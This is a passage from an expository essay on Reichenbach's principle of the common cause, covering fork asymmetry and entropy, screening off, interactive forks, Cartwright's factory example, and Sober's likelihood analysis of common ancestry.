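Sober and Barrett also construct a fork open to the past. Many things, such as pulsars and planets with seasons, alternate between two states on their own. If we choose two unrelated ones with a similar rhythm, their states will be correlated. Each then sends a signal to a receiver, which switches on with probabilities chosen to satisfy the equation above. The receiver screens off the two processes from each other, although no earlier common cause does. The second law does not rule this out, since it applies only to closed systems and this arrangement need not be closed. Someone who believes that every correlation has a common cause will reject the example, but Reichenbach could not do so on that ground, because he meant to derive this belief from the second law.

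Researchers who infer the direction of causation from statistics now rely mainly on colliders, which are common effects of two or more causes. Glymour concludes that the facts are "almost the reverse" of Reichenbach's reasoning, because common effects are a better guide to direction than common causes.

### Footprints and entropy

Reichenbach expected correlations to have causes in the past because he compared them to states of low entropy. The entropy of a gas is higher the more evenly its particles are spread over the states available to them. According to the second law, the entropy of an isolated system can increase but practically never decreases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Fork Asymmetry and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* illustrates the idea with footprints on a beach. They differ from the smooth, high-entropy state that wind and water would produce, so they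 can't have formed by themselves, and somebody must have walked there earlier.

We can calculate an entropy for the theatre troupe in the same way. On any night, both actors are ill, only one of them is, only the other is, or neither is. If these four possibilities have probabilities p₁ to p₄, the entropy is

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + p₄ log p₄).

The actual probabilities of 0.073, 0.097, 0.097 and 0.733 give an entropy of about 1.26 bits. If each actor were ill just as often but independently of the other, the entropy would be about 1.32 bits. Any correlation at these rates of illness lowers the entropy below that value. Reichenbach therefore thought that when we find a correlation we should look for an earlier interaction that produced it, just as we do when we find footprints.

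To turn the analogy into a derivation, he added a hypothesis about what he called branch systems. These are parts of the universe that separate from the rest, often in a state of low entropy, and then remain nearly isolated for a time, like the beach after the walker has left. According to the hypothesis, entropy increases in almost all of them in the same direction of time as in the universe as a whole. Klimenko (2019), in *Mixing, tunnelling and the direction of time*, notes that Ludwig Boltzmann thought this agreement followed from the overall increase, while Reichenbach insisted that it was a separate assumption. Reichenbach claimed that, given the second law and the branch hypothesis, the common cause principle "does not represent a new assumption".

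If the derivation succeeded, the common cause principle would be a fact about the physical world, with the same support as the second law. But the second law applies to the entropy of a gas, which depends on the arrangement of its particles. The 1.26 bits summarise how often two people were ill over many nights, and the second law does not imply that this figure must increase, particularly as actors who eat in restaurants are not an isolated system. Klimenko adds that even where we can assign an entropy to ordinary objects, such as a pack of cards, shuffling changes it by a tiny amount compared with the thermodynamic entropy. Reichenbach remarked that we can put cards back in order but can't return molecules exactly to where they were.

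In 1987 the philosopher Paul Horwich objected that we often infer a past interaction from a state of high entropy. Someone who finds a city in ruins may conclude that it was bombed, although rubble has higher entropy than the buildings it came from. A defender of Reichenbach might answer that the inference depends on particular features of the rubble, such as craters, that do not form by themselves. But the inference then depends on whether the city would have reached this state without interference, not on whether its entropy is low. Neglected buildings eventually fall down, for example, but a whole city of them would not collapse in one night without interference.

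### A later event for every earlier one

Classical mechanics raises a more general problem for the fork asymmetry. Arntzenius (1993) argues in *The Common Cause Principle* that if the complete state of the world at any time determines its complete state at every other time, then every earlier event that screens off a correlation has a later counterpart.

Suppose that the actors eat at noon and are ill by the evening. Many different complete states of the world at noon include tainted food. If we could trace each of these states forward to midnight, we would have a set of midnight states, and the world would be in one of them at midnight if and only if the food had been tainted at noon. If any set of states counts as an event, this set is an event that happens after the illnesses. It has exactly the same probabilistic relations to the illnesses as the tainted food does, so it meets all four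 of Reichenbach's conditions. The same procedure works for every common cause, so all forks are closed and a definition that relies on open forks never applies.

One natural reply is that the midnight event is hardly an event at all. The states in question may differ in almost every respect, and checking whether the world was in one of them might require examining particles over a vast region, whereas tainted food is a single thing in a single place. Perhaps the asymmetry holds among natural events.

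Arntzenius answers one version of this reply with a story about Cleopatra, who wants to sacrifice about fifty slaves and has a poison so strong that a single molecule kills. She puts one molecule into each of a hundred goblets of wine, lets the molecules drift about, and orders a hundred slaves to drink half a goblet each. Those who swallow the poison die after both their hands turn red, so the reddening of one hand is correlated with the reddening of the other. The earlier event that screens them off, the presence of the molecule in the half that the slave drank, is too small to observe. Death is observable and also screens them off. If we consider only events large enough to observe, the fork is open to the past, and Reichenbach's definition would put the deaths before the red hands.

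The position of a molecule in a goblet is still a fairly simple condition, so a defender could define natural events by simplicity and location rather than size. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that statistical mechanics gives no principled reason to expect that the earlier event will always be the more coherent one. Yet dropping all restrictions would make the common cause principle trivial. In a deterministic world, the state of things a century ago already settled whether each actor would be ill tonight. We could group the possible states of the world at that time by which actors would be ill, and no correlation would remain within any group, but nobody would call this grouping a common cause.

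Arntzenius nevertheless proved a restricted version of the principle. Suppose that two systems start out in statistically independent states, that each interacts with a third system but not with the other, and that everything develops deterministically. Then some feature of the third system screens off every property of the first from every property of the second. Once this feature is held fixed, whether either of the first two systems has a given property depends only on that system's own initial state. Since the initial states are independent, so are the properties. Later events can also screen off the properties, but they generally involve all three systems and whatever these have since interacted with, while the earlier one is a feature of the third system alone.

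This recovers much of the asymmetry Reichenbach wanted, but only because the proof assumes the systems are independent at the beginning. If we assumed they were independent at the end instead, we could run the proof backwards and conclude that correlations have compact common effects.

### Independent beginnings

Price calls this assumption the principle of the independence of incoming influences. Systems about to interact for the first time are uncorrelated unless they already have a common cause, whereas systems that have interacted are often correlated. Klimenko reports Price's warning that physicists often build such seemingly obvious ideas about causes into their theories without noticing. Such a theory can't explain the direction of time because it already presupposes one.

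Oliver Penrose and I. C. Percival proposed a related principle in 1962, the law of conditional independence, and treated it as a law of physics. It concerns two regions of space and time, A and B, and a third region, C. C runs through the shared past of A and B and separates A's side from B's, so that no influence travelling at or below the speed of light can reach both without passing through C. According to the law, what happens in A is independent of what happens in B, given the complete state of C.

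Uffink's *The principle of the common cause faces the Bernstein paradox* (1999) considers this version more viable than Reichenbach's, which is difficult to extend to more than two events. This version avoids the question of whether a common cause has been overlooked, because the influence of any common cause would have to pass through the barrier. But an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the barrier must stretch back to the beginning of time and need not contain the common causes themselves. Reichenbach's principle can't be derived from the law, and the law can't be used to identify the cause of a particular correlation. It also can't define which direction the past is, because it is stated in terms of the past.

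Horwich tried to explain the independence instead of postulating it, by suggesting that the microscopic conditions of the early universe were chaotic and therefore uncorrelated. The same Stanford entry shows that they can't all have been uncorrelated. If two independent quantities are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, their sum and their difference are not independent, because when the sum is 2 or −2, the difference must be 0. So even if chaos makes some quantities independent, it makes others dependent. Sober and Barrett add that Horwich assumes the two actors eat together. His argument may justify inferring tainted food from their illnesses, but not inferring that they share meals.

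However, chaos makes microscopic conditions in separate places independent, and the Stanford entry argues that this is enough for the principle to hold for most of the correlations people care about. For example, once the actors have eaten, the other factors that determine whether each falls ill are in different bodies. On this view, the common cause principle has the same origin as the increase of entropy, but no fundamental law implies it, and it holds only approximately and for suitably chosen quantities. If so, Reichenbach was right that the principle and the second law are connected but wrong to think that one follows from the other.

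Klimenko illustrates the connection with a chemical reaction in which molecules A and B join to form AB, and AB splits into A and B again. Let N with a subscript stand for the number of molecules of each kind and V for the volume of the container. If A and B are independent before they meet, they join at a rate of K × N_A × N_B / V, where K is a constant. AB splits at a rate of K × N_AB. The entropy of the mixture then changes at the rate

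dS/dt = K × (N_AB − N_A N_B / V) × ln[V × N_AB / (N_A N_B)].

The bracket and the logarithm are both positive when N_AB is greater than N_A N_B / V and both negative when it is smaller, so their product is never negative and entropy never falls. If we assume instead that A and B are independent after they separate, and that what happens depends on the later state, the two rates are swapped and entropy never rises. Klimenko thus derives an increase in entropy from independent causes, whereas Reichenbach wanted to derive the common cause principle from the increase in entropy. Neither derivation explains why influences are independent before they meet but not afterwards.

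Klimenko doubts that the low entropy of the early universe is a sufficient explanation, although many physicists and philosophers think it is the ultimate one. In his thought experiment about mixing, a cylinder of particles has been in equilibrium for a very long time, far from all other matter. A piston opens up a second chamber behind a membrane that the particles can cross only occasionally, and then closes it again by the same movement in reverse. The number of particles in the second chamber lags behind its changing volume. This lag distinguishes earlier from later, although the piston's movement doesn't. Klimenko argues that the long equilibrium has erased all information about the beginning of the universe, so some undiscovered mechanism, which he calls the "time primer", must give the particles their direction in time.

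The experiment is less conclusive than it seems, because we expect the lag if we assume that the particles' exact positions and velocities beforehand are unrelated to how the piston will move, which is again the independence of incoming influences. Philosophers also disagree about whether a low-entropy beginning is enough to explain the parallel increase of entropy in branch systems. David Albert and Jill North think it is, while Eric Winsberg agrees with Reichenbach that a separate assumption is needed.

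Rovelli (2022), in *Back to Reichenbach*, argues that Reichenbach's book still offers the best account of the physical basis of causes and of time's direction, once we add recent results on cosmology, records and agency. Earman (2026), in *The Unprincipled Principle of Common Cause*, condemns the attempt to derive temporal order from statistics, though he thinks that testing common cause explanations against modern physics is still instructive. He also argues that the four conditions look precise but are too vague and ambiguous for us to judge easily whether a supposed counterexample refutes the principle.

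## Chancy causes and unexplained correlations, 1975 to 2007

Reichenbach meant his principle to hold in a world where causes may make their effects merely probable. His former student Wesley Salmon began to build a theory of scientific explanation on the principle in 1975. In *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, Salmon (1978) regretted that philosophers had mostly overlooked it since 1956. Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, denied that science needs it. During this and later disputes, philosophers devised examples in which a chancy cause fails to screen off its effects from one another.

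### Molecules as a common cause

Salmon thought that regularities call for causal explanations. Sailors knew long before Newton that the tides vary with the moon, but nobody understood why until he explained it by gravity. The causes need not determine their effects. Among 2,235 soldiers who were near an atomic bomb test in 1957, eight later had leukaemia. Such exposure raises the probability of the disease considerably, though it remains well below 1 in 100. Two neighbours who live 2 kilometres from an atomic explosion are therefore much more likely both to get leukaemia than two people chosen at random. The radiation reaches and harms each of them separately, so the explosion screens off one illness from the other, as Reichenbach required.

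Salmon also used the principle to argue for scientific realism, the view that the unobservable things in successful theories really exist. His example was Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, which is a standard quantity of a substance. One way to find it is to watch smoke particles jitter in a gas. At equilibrium, the gas molecules have the same average kinetic energy as the smoke particles, so an experimenter who also knows how fast the molecules move can work out the mass of each one, and from that the number in a mole.

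Another way to find the number of particles in a mole is to pass an electric current through a solution of a silver salt and measure the silver that collects on the electrode. A mole of silver takes 96,487 coulombs of charge. If silver travels through the solution as ions that each carry the charge of one electron, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, then a mole contains 96,487 / (1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹) ions, or about 6.02 × 10²³. Experiments with the smoke particles and with X-rays scattered by crystals give the same number, within experimental error. Salmon thought that without atoms, molecules and ions, this agreement would be as miraculous as if California grew the same number of grapes as Brazil grew coffee beans every year.

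He conceded that the common cause here is a constant structure and not an event. Because Avogadro's number is the same in every experiment, the two methods' results agree but are not correlated in the probabilistic sense. The argument must therefore rest on the broader idea that agreement between independent methods needs a shared explanation, and Reichenbach's formulas do not support that idea.

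An example in *Unification and Scientific Realism Revisited* (Forster 1986) fits the formulas better. Suppose an experimenter compares many objects with a standard weight, first on a balance and then by how far each stretches a spring. An object that counts as twice as heavy on the balance also stretches the spring about twice as far, so the two sets of results are correlated. Forster explains the correlation by saying that both procedures measure one property, mass, but he denies that this is a common cause explanation. Yet mass varies from object to object and affects both the balance and the spring. Among objects of the same mass, the results differ only through measurement error, and the balance's errors are independent of the spring's. Mass therefore looks like an ordinary common cause that screens off its effects from each other.

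### Must science explain every correlation?

Van Fraassen is an empiricist who holds that science aims at theories that fit everything observable. A scientist can use a theory about molecules without believing that molecules exist. The common cause principle threatens this position only if science has to find a cause for every correlation, including an unobservable cause when no observable one explains the correlation. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen replied that science does not have to do this. Modern physicists accept quantum mechanics, which predicts correlations between distant particles without supplying a common cause that screens them off.

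Van Fraassen (1982), in *The Charybdis of Realism*, considered another argument for demanding causes. If nothing makes litmus paper turn red in acid, the argument goes, its having always done so is a coincidence, and we have no reason to expect it to continue. A man falling from the Empire State Building is unharmed so far, so past experience supports his expecting to stay unharmed, just as it supports our expecting the sun to rise. It seems that we can tell good expectations from bad ones only if we know what mechanism is at work. Van Fraassen answered that a well-supported theory justifies us in expecting whatever correlations it predicts, whether or not it explains them causally. This seems right. A bystander needs the law of falling bodies to know what will happen to the man, but does not need to know what causes gravity.

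In a companion paper, *Rational Belief and the Common Cause Principle*, van Fraassen agreed with Salmon that the concept of a common cause is central and doubted only that it applies everywhere. Spohn quotes his conclusion that the principle is "a tactical maxim of scientific inquiry and theory construction", which a rational person may accept or reject. This maxim is less demanding than Popper's rule that scientists should never give up the search for explanations, because somebody who follows it can stop looking once a theory without common causes fits the phenomena.

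Forster agreed that science has no general duty to find common causes, but he thought that van Fraassen could not explain why scientists unify their theories. If scientists treated mass on the balance and mass on the spring as two separate quantities, they could choose the numbers for each to fit its own data as closely as possible. They instead treat them as a single quantity, even though using the same numbers for both makes the fit slightly worse. This choice makes sense if mass is real. An empiricist can answer that a good theory must also fit future observations, and that theories with fewer adjustable numbers often predict better.

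### Causes that make their effects less likely

Two of Reichenbach's four conditions require a common cause to raise the probability of each effect. Salmon, in *Probabilistic Causality*, doubted that causes always do this. In one of his examples, an atom in its fourth energy level drops to the third with probability 3/4 and to the second with probability 1/4. From the third level it drops to the first with probability 3/4, and from the second it does so with probability 1/4. At the outset, its probability of reaching the first level is therefore 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4, or 10/16. If it drops to the second level, that probability falls to 1/4. Yet if it then reaches the first level, its time in the second is part of the causal chain that led there.

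Some philosophers tried to remove such cases by describing the cause more fully or by adding intermediate steps. For instance, hitting a branch usually makes a golf ball less likely to go into the hole, but hitting it at exactly the right angle may make the ball more likely to go in. Salmon admitted that these methods often work, but he doubted that they could help with the atom, which has no further relevant properties and passes through nothing between one level and the next.

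The common cause principle does not need these two conditions. Spohn points out that two events are also positively correlated if their common cause lowers the probability of both, because the two negative differences in Reichenbach's formula have a positive product. A cause that raises one probability and lowers the other produces a negative correlation, which also needs explaining. Spohn therefore requires only that the common cause raise or lower the probability of each effect. Real chance is a bigger problem for the other two conditions, which concern screening off.

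### What a perfect correlation demands

Suppose that A and B always occur together and that C screens them off from each other. Write p for P(A | C).

1. Since A and B always occur together, P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) = P(B | C) = p.
2. Since C screens off A from B, P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C) = p².
3. So p = p², which is true only if p is 0 or 1.

The same steps apply to the absence of C, so whether C occurs determines whether A and B do. Requiring a screening cause for every perfect correlation without a direct causal link therefore means requiring that something determine all the correlated events. Suppes and Zanotti published a theorem on this connection in 1976, and van Fraassen proved a version for pairs of experiments that always have opposite results. He doubted that Reichenbach had noticed the consequence, since Reichenbach designed the principle so that causal explanation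 would not require determinism.

The demand still allows some chance, because the proof does not require C to have a cause. If a random decay sets off two perfect detectors, the decay determines both signals, although nothing determined the decay. Chance can operate before the causal paths to A and B divide, but not at the point where they divide or later.

San Pedro and Suárez rightly stress that perfect correlation is a special case, and that a chancy cause can screen off an imperfect correlation. But a nearly perfect correlation requires a nearly deterministic cause. Let a and b be the probabilities of A and B when C occurs. If C screens them off, the probability that exactly one of them occurs is b(1 − a) + (1 − b)a. This is a weighted average of 1 − a and a, so it can't be smaller than both. If exactly one of A and B occurs on only 1% of the occasions when C occurs, a must be at most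 0.01 or at least 0.99.

### Collisions and breakages

By 1978 van Fraassen had convinced Salmon that some common causes do not screen off their effects, though the two disagreed about why. Salmon called the pattern an interactive fork. In his simplest example, a pool player has an even chance of sinking the 8-ball, and the balls are placed so that the cue ball will drop into another pocket if the 8-ball goes in and almost never otherwise. If we ignore the rare exceptions, once the player attempts the shot, each ball has a probability of 1/2 of dropping, and the probability that both drop is also 1/2, rather than the 1/4 that independence would give. The shot is therefore a common cause that does not screen off one ball's drop from the other's.

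Salmon considered the reply that a later event, the motion of both balls just after they collide, screens off the two balls' dropping from each other. He found it artificial to combine the two motions into one event, and thought a good theory should need only the shot and the two balls dropping. But the exact speed and direction of the cue ball just before the collision also screens them off, and that is an ordinary common cause, so a defender of Reichenbach does not need a combined event. "The player attempts the shot" is a rough description of this cause, so the example does not count against a principle about complete common causes.

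In Salmon's other example, physics seems to rule out a finer description. In Compton scattering, a high-energy photon hits an electron and passes on some of its energy. Energy is conserved, so the two particles' energies afterwards must add up to roughly the photon's original energy. Suppose the photon has a 0.1 probability of keeping an energy within a certain narrow range, and the electron has a 0.1 probability of leaving with the matching energy. The probability of both is then 0.1, whereas screening off would require 0.01. According to standard quantum mechanics, no fact about the particles beforehand determines how they will share the energy.

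Van Fraassen's example was an atom that emits two particles when something strikes it. Conservation of momentum makes them leave at matching angles. If the collision gives a certain pair of angles a probability r between 0 and 1, each particle takes its angle with probability r, and both do with probability r, instead of the r² that screening off would require. San Pedro and Suárez add an atom that breaks into three pieces. The direction of one piece does not fix the direction of another, so a chancy cause might screen off any two of them. But the directions of two pieces together fix the direction of the third. A cause that screened off the third piece from the other two together would have to determine its direction, which a chancy cause does not do.

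Salmon suggested why Reichenbach had missed the interactive fork. In many of Reichenbach's examples, as with the blown fuse that puts out both lamps, the cause makes both effects certain. The effects then always occur together and the cause still screens them off, so these cases do not show the difference between the two kinds of fork.

Salmon came to think that probabilities alone could not identify causes, so he relied on physical processes that can carry a mark. A car that scrapes a wall keeps the scratch as it drives on, whereas its shadow, bent by the same wall, recovers its shape at once. Two processes interact when they cross and both change in correlated ways, as a photon and an electron do when they collide. Two beams of light normally cross without changing, so they do not interact. On this view, a correlation between separate events must come either from a process that connects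 them or from a common cause, which may or may not screen the events off from each other.

Van Fraassen replied that this gave up the argument for realism. Forster quotes his remark that any weakening of the principle is "an agreement to leave some sorts of 'cosmic coincidences' unexplained". If Salmon can leave part of a correlation unexplained, an empiricist can leave the rest unexplained too. Forster objects that van Fraassen wrongly assumes that explaining a correlation means making it disappear. Even Reichenbach's explanations leave correlations in place, since they rely on correlations between the common cause and each of its effects.

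Salmon's argument for molecules also makes no use of screening off. It relies only on the qualitative part of the principle, that correlations have some causal explanation, and interactive forks are compatible with that. But Spohn gives van Fraassen's reason for requiring screening off, which is that if A and B are still correlated once C is fixed, something remains to be explained. Without the requirement, any trivial shared influence might pass for the explanation of a strong correlation. Salmon can answer that in a collision the conservation law explains the remaining correlation. This is a good answer where there is such a law, but it does not justify dropping the requirement elsewhere.

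The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday version, based on arguments by Salmon and, later, Gerhard Schurz. A 2-kilogram brick falls on a sharp edge and breaks in two at a place that nothing determines. If one piece weighs 1.2 kilograms, the other must weigh 0.8. Let each of these outcomes have probability r. They then occur together with probability r, which is greater than r², and no event before the break can screen them off without determining them.

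A defender of the principle can reply that the crack is a common cause that screens off the two readings, because it comes before anybody weighs the pieces and its position determines both readings. If we consider the weights at the moment of breaking, the crack is no longer earlier, but then it's doubtful whether the two weights are separate events. This defence is weaker for the photon and the electron, because quantum theory need not assign a definite value to the energy that passes between them until somebody measures it.

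The brick example counts at most against the claim that the quantitative part of the principle is a necessary truth. It does not threaten the principle as a contingent fact, because classical physics does not describe processes that combine chance with conservation laws. Compton scattering is a real process, so if quantum chance is fundamental, it threatens the quantitative part even as a contingent fact. Neither example threatens the qualitative part, because the correlation in each has an obvious causal source.

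### Cartwright's factory

Cartwright (1993), in *Marks and probabilities*, denied that Reichenbach's principle provides a general criterion for common causes. Her best-known example, which she discussed again in *Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition* (1999), involves no conservation law. A factory makes a chemical for treating sewage by a process that succeeds, purely by chance, 80% of the time. When the process succeeds, it yields both the chemical and a pollutant, and when it fails, it yields neither. Neither substance causes the other. Given that the process has started, both appear with probability 0.8, but if the process screened them off from each other, that probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

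In San Pedro and Suárez's version of the story, the managers defend themselves with Reichenbach's condition. They argue that if their process had caused both the chemical and the pollutant, the two would be independent once the process had started. Since the two are not independent, they say, something else must have caused the pollutant. This is plainly a bad excuse. Cartwright concluded that "where causes act probabilistically, screening-off is not valid", and that investigators must use judgement before relying on it.

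A common cause can act by chance and still screen off its effects, as the explosion in Salmon's example does with the neighbours' illnesses. Cartwright's explanation was that Reichenbach's condition is "tailored to cases where the cause operates independently" on each effect. The factory's process does not, because it has a single chance of working and makes both substances if it works. She proposed a more general condition that allows for such causes, but San Pedro and Suárez report that it too fails for some perfect correlations.

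According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Glymour objected that no such factory exists. This is a fair reply if the principle is a contingent fact, but if it is a conceptual truth about causation, a merely conceivable factory could refute it. And although real factories may not behave this way, some atomic nuclei seem to. A radium nucleus has an even chance of decaying within about 1,600 years. If it decays, it leaves a radon nucleus and emits an alpha particle, and otherwise neither appears. Each product therefore has probability 1/2, and so does the pair, whereas the pair would have probability 1/4 if the products were independent.

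Other critics reply that Cartwright has described the cause too coarsely. There may be an intermediate event, the process's firing, between the start of the process and the appearance of the two substances. Both substances appear if the process fires and neither appears otherwise, so the firing screens them off from each other. The decay of the radium nucleus likewise screens off the later traces of the alpha particle from those of the radon. San Pedro and Suárez agree that investigators can rarely be sure they have listed every relevant cause. They don't think this refutes Cartwright, who uses the factory only to show that a common cause might fail to screen off its effects.

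In an actual chemical plant, it would be sensible to look for a finer description, and an engineer would probably find one. But Cartwright can stipulate that the process produces both substances directly, so no firing comes before them. Anyone who insists that there must still be a prior firing is committed, by the three-line proof, to an event that determines both substances before they appear. There may be such an event, but that needs an argument, and appealing to the common cause principle would assume what is in dispute.

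Spohn derives a version of the principle from a definition of causation in terms of probability. He proves that two variables are independent once we fix all the variables that can influence both. His proof assumes that simultaneous variables are independent given everything that came before them. If the chemical and the pollutant appear at the same moment, the factory violates this assumption. Spohn suspects that descriptions of the world that violate it are incomplete, at least outside quantum physics. So the factory challenges the assumption but does not contradict his definition of causation. Papineau ties causation to deterministic laws, so for him the principle does not apply to a process that involves pure chance.

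*A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation* (2020) accepts the factory example but denies that the whole correlation is causal. It suggests that once the process occurs, a further, non-causal dependence links the two substances, and that a model can represent this link separately without violating the causal Markov condition, which extends Reichenbach's principle to whole graphs. This is a reasonable way to model the factory, but it leaves part of the correlation between two separate substances without a causal explanation, and Reichenbach wanted causes to account for all of it.

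Inspectors who find the pollutant and the chemical together would be right to look for a common cause, and they would find the process. But if they also required a common cause to screen off the correlation, they would reject the true cause and accept the managers' excuse. The factory example therefore does not count against the principle as advice to look for common causes, but it does count against using screening off to test for them.

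### Changing one effect at a time

Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended screening off in *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition* (1999). They started from the idea that a cause is a means of changing its effects. If the chemical does not cause the pollutant, somebody who acts on the chemical alone will not change the pollutant. When all the common causes are held fixed, whatever still makes the chemical vary acts on it separately, just as that person would, so this variation should be unrelated to the pollutant, as screening off requires.

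The argument is persuasive when something makes the chemical vary. For example, if a sticking valve reduces the yield of the chemical in some runs but has no effect on the pollutant, these variations will not affect the pollutant either. In Cartwright's factory, however, the outcome varies by pure chance, without any separate influence. A worker could drain the chemical and leave the pollutant in place. This would confirm that the chemical does not cause the pollutant, but the next run would still produce both or neither.

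A defender could say that whether the principle applies depends on whether somebody can interfere with the production of each substance separately. If an engineer could stop the pollutant from forming without affecting the chemical's formation, there would seem to be two mechanisms, and it would be strange for them to succeed and fail together by chance. If no such change is possible, there is one mechanism with one chance outcome, and the defender can exclude it from the principle. Cartwright could accept nearly all of this, since she also thinks that Reichenbach's condition suits causes that produce their effects independently. They would still disagree about whether a principle with this restriction is a general truth about common causes.

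### When are two events distinct?

Some correlations have nothing to do with causes because the correlated events are partly the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a dart that can land anywhere on a board by pure chance. Region B covers half the board, and region A covers a quarter of the board and lies entirely inside B. If every point is equally likely, the dart lands in both regions with probability 1/4, whereas independence would give 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The throw causes the dart to land where it does, but neither the throw nor anything else screens off landing in A from landing in B.

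This example is easy to realise, because photons that pass through a narrow slit and hit a screen can serve as the darts if quantum chance is real. An unrestricted common cause principle is therefore false even as a contingent claim about our world. The usual remedy is to restrict the principle to distinct events. The philosopher David Lewis needed the same restriction for his theory of causation, according to which, roughly, an effect would not have happened without its cause. Somebody who had not typed the letters "Lew" would not have typed "Lewis", but typing the first three letters is part of typing the name, not a cause of it. Lewis did not count two events as distinct if one logically implies the other or lies within it in space and time.

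This rule deals with A and B, but not with regions that merely overlap. If each region covers half the board and their overlap covers 45% of the board, the dart lands in both with probability 0.45, whereas independence would give 0.25. Lewis's rule does not apply because neither region contains the other, yet the correlation still seems to come from the shared area.

Excluding events that overlap too much would exclude far more than dartboards. We can represent the possible states of any system as points in a diagram, with areas standing for probabilities. In the diagram for the theatre troupe, the leading lady is ill in a region with an area of 0.17, and the leading man is ill in another of the same size. The regions share an area of 0.073, but would share only 0.029 if the illnesses were independent. Every positively correlated pair overlaps more than it would if the events were independent,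 so a ban on excessive overlap would exclude every correlation the principle is meant to explain.

The difference seems to be that a single landing puts the dart in both regions, whereas the two illnesses happen in different bodies. But requiring distinct events to happen in different places would be too strict, because a patient's fever and rash occur in the same body, and a doctor is right to look for an infection that caused both.

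Hausman and Woodward's idea suggests a better test, which is whether someone could act on one of the correlated things without acting on the other. A drug may lower the patient's fever without affecting the rash, but nobody can act separately on whether the dart is in one region and whether it is in the other, because whoever places the dart settles both at once. The test relies on the idea of acting on one thing and not another, which is already causal. Reichenbach wanted to explain causal order in terms of probabilities, so he could not have used this test to say which correlations his principle covers.

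## Common ancestors, sea levels and bread prices: Sober's challenge from 1984

The factory and dartboard examples cast doubt on screening off, but nobody doubts that the factory's process caused both the chemical and the pollutant. Elliott Sober questioned the qualitative part of the principle, the claim that every correlation has a causal explanation. From 1984 he argued that whether a match is evidence of a common cause depends on the alternative explanations. He later described a correlation that seems to have no causal explanation.

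### When a match is evidence

Sober (1984), in *Common Cause Explanation*, took his approach from evolutionary biology, where researchers infer common ancestors from the traits that species share. He asked when a common cause explains a match better than separate causes do. He compared the two hypotheses using the law of likelihood, which he later applied to Reichenbach's cube. Under this law, the ratio of an observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses measures how strongly the observation favours one over the other.

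Salmon had used the example of two students who hand in identical essays. Suppose both essays date the Battle of Hastings to 1067, a mistake that 2% of students make. If the students worked separately, the probability that both make it is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. If both copied a third essay, which was as likely as any other to contain the mistake, the probability is 0.02. The match is therefore 50 times as probable if they copied. If both essays give the correct date, as 90% of students do, the probability of a match is 0.81 if they worked separately and 0.9 if they copied, so the match is only weak evidence of copying.

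Some matches favour separate causes. Students who plan to cheat together may choose different topics to avoid suspicion. If there are ten topics and students who work alone choose at random, two of them pick the same one with probability 0.1. If two students who plan to cheat together do so with probability 0.02, a match is five times as probable when the students worked separately.

Species are more complicated than copied essays, because descendants often differ from their ancestors. Let c be the probability that an ancestor had a certain trait. Let a be the probability that a species has the trait if its ancestor did, and b the probability that it has the trait if its ancestor didn't. If two species share an ancestor and then evolve independently, both have the trait with probability

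ca² + (1 − c)b².

If they have separate ancestors, the probability is

[ca + (1 − c)b]².

The first is larger by c(1 − c)(a − b)², which is Reichenbach's formula for two effects that depend on their common cause in the same way.

Suppose a useless trait was rare among ancestors (c = 0.01), species usually keep it (a = 0.9), and it hardly ever evolves afresh (b = 0.001). An adaptive trait, such as the streamlined shape of sharks and dolphins, tends to evolve wherever animals need it, so its b might be 0.8, with a and c unchanged.

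| Observation | Probability with a common ancestor | Probability with separate ancestors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the useless trait | 0.0081 | 0.0001 | 81 |
| Only the first has the useless trait | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| Neither has the useless trait | 0.9881 | 0.9801 | 1.01 |
| Both have the adaptive trait | 0.6417 | 0.6416 | 1.0002 |

The match in the useless trait strongly favours a common ancestor, while the match in the adaptive trait supports the two hypotheses almost equally. If only one species has the useless trait, the mismatch favours separate ancestors by about five to one.

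Sober finds this reasoning in Darwin. The notice for his Toronto lecture, CHSTM's *Elliott Sober* (2025), says Darwin assumed that similarity is evidence for common ancestry and that adaptive similarities are weaker evidence than nonadaptive ones. *modus darwin and the real modus darvinii* objects that Darwin argued from homologies, which are corresponding structures such as the bones of a hand and a wing, and not from similarity as such. It also accuses Sober of neglecting convergent evolution, in which separate lineages come to resemble each other. The second objection seems unfair to the likelihood comparison, because b is the probability of such convergence, and a high b makes the adaptive match nearly worthless as evidence. The first is stronger, because a ratio of 1.0002 is technically evidence but too weak for any biologist to report.

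Biologists who use cladistic parsimony also give some matches no weight. They prefer the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Humans and lizards have five toes on each foot and horses have one, but the ancestor of all three had five, so only the horse's lineage had to change, whichever two are most closely related. A match in hair does count. Humans and horses have hair and lizards don't, and hair needs to have evolved only once if humans and horses are the closest relatives. In *Parsimony, Likelihood, and the Principle of the Common Cause*, Sober (1987) conceded that his earlier attempt to justify this method by likelihoods was incomplete, but he still considered the method a counterexample to Reichenbach's and Salmon's principle. It is at least a counterexample to the idea that every match calls for a common cause of its own. All three animals share an ancestor whichever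 tree is right, and the biologist wants to know which two share a more recent one.

The table depends on numbers that the hypothesis of common ancestry does not supply. Forster argued in *Sober's Principle of Common Cause and The Problem of Comparing Incomplete Hypotheses* that a causal hypothesis usually leaves open how probable its initial conditions are, so it does not give the observations a definite probability, and that Sober's way around this problem fails. If half of all ancestors had the useless trait, the ratio in the first row would fall from 81 to 2. It would still favour a common ancestor, as it does for any c between 0 and 1, provided that c is the same under both hypotheses. The result would reverse if separate ancestors were certain to have the trait and a common ancestor had it with probability 0.01. Biologists can often estimate such numbers from other species.

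### Rising water and dearer bread

By the 1980s, Salmon held that Reichenbach's principle would have been satisfactory if quantum mechanics had not upset the classical picture of causes. Sober disagreed. He first presented a counterexample that does not involve quantum mechanics in *The principle of the common cause*, and later defended it against several replies in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices, and the principle of the common cause* (Sober 2001).

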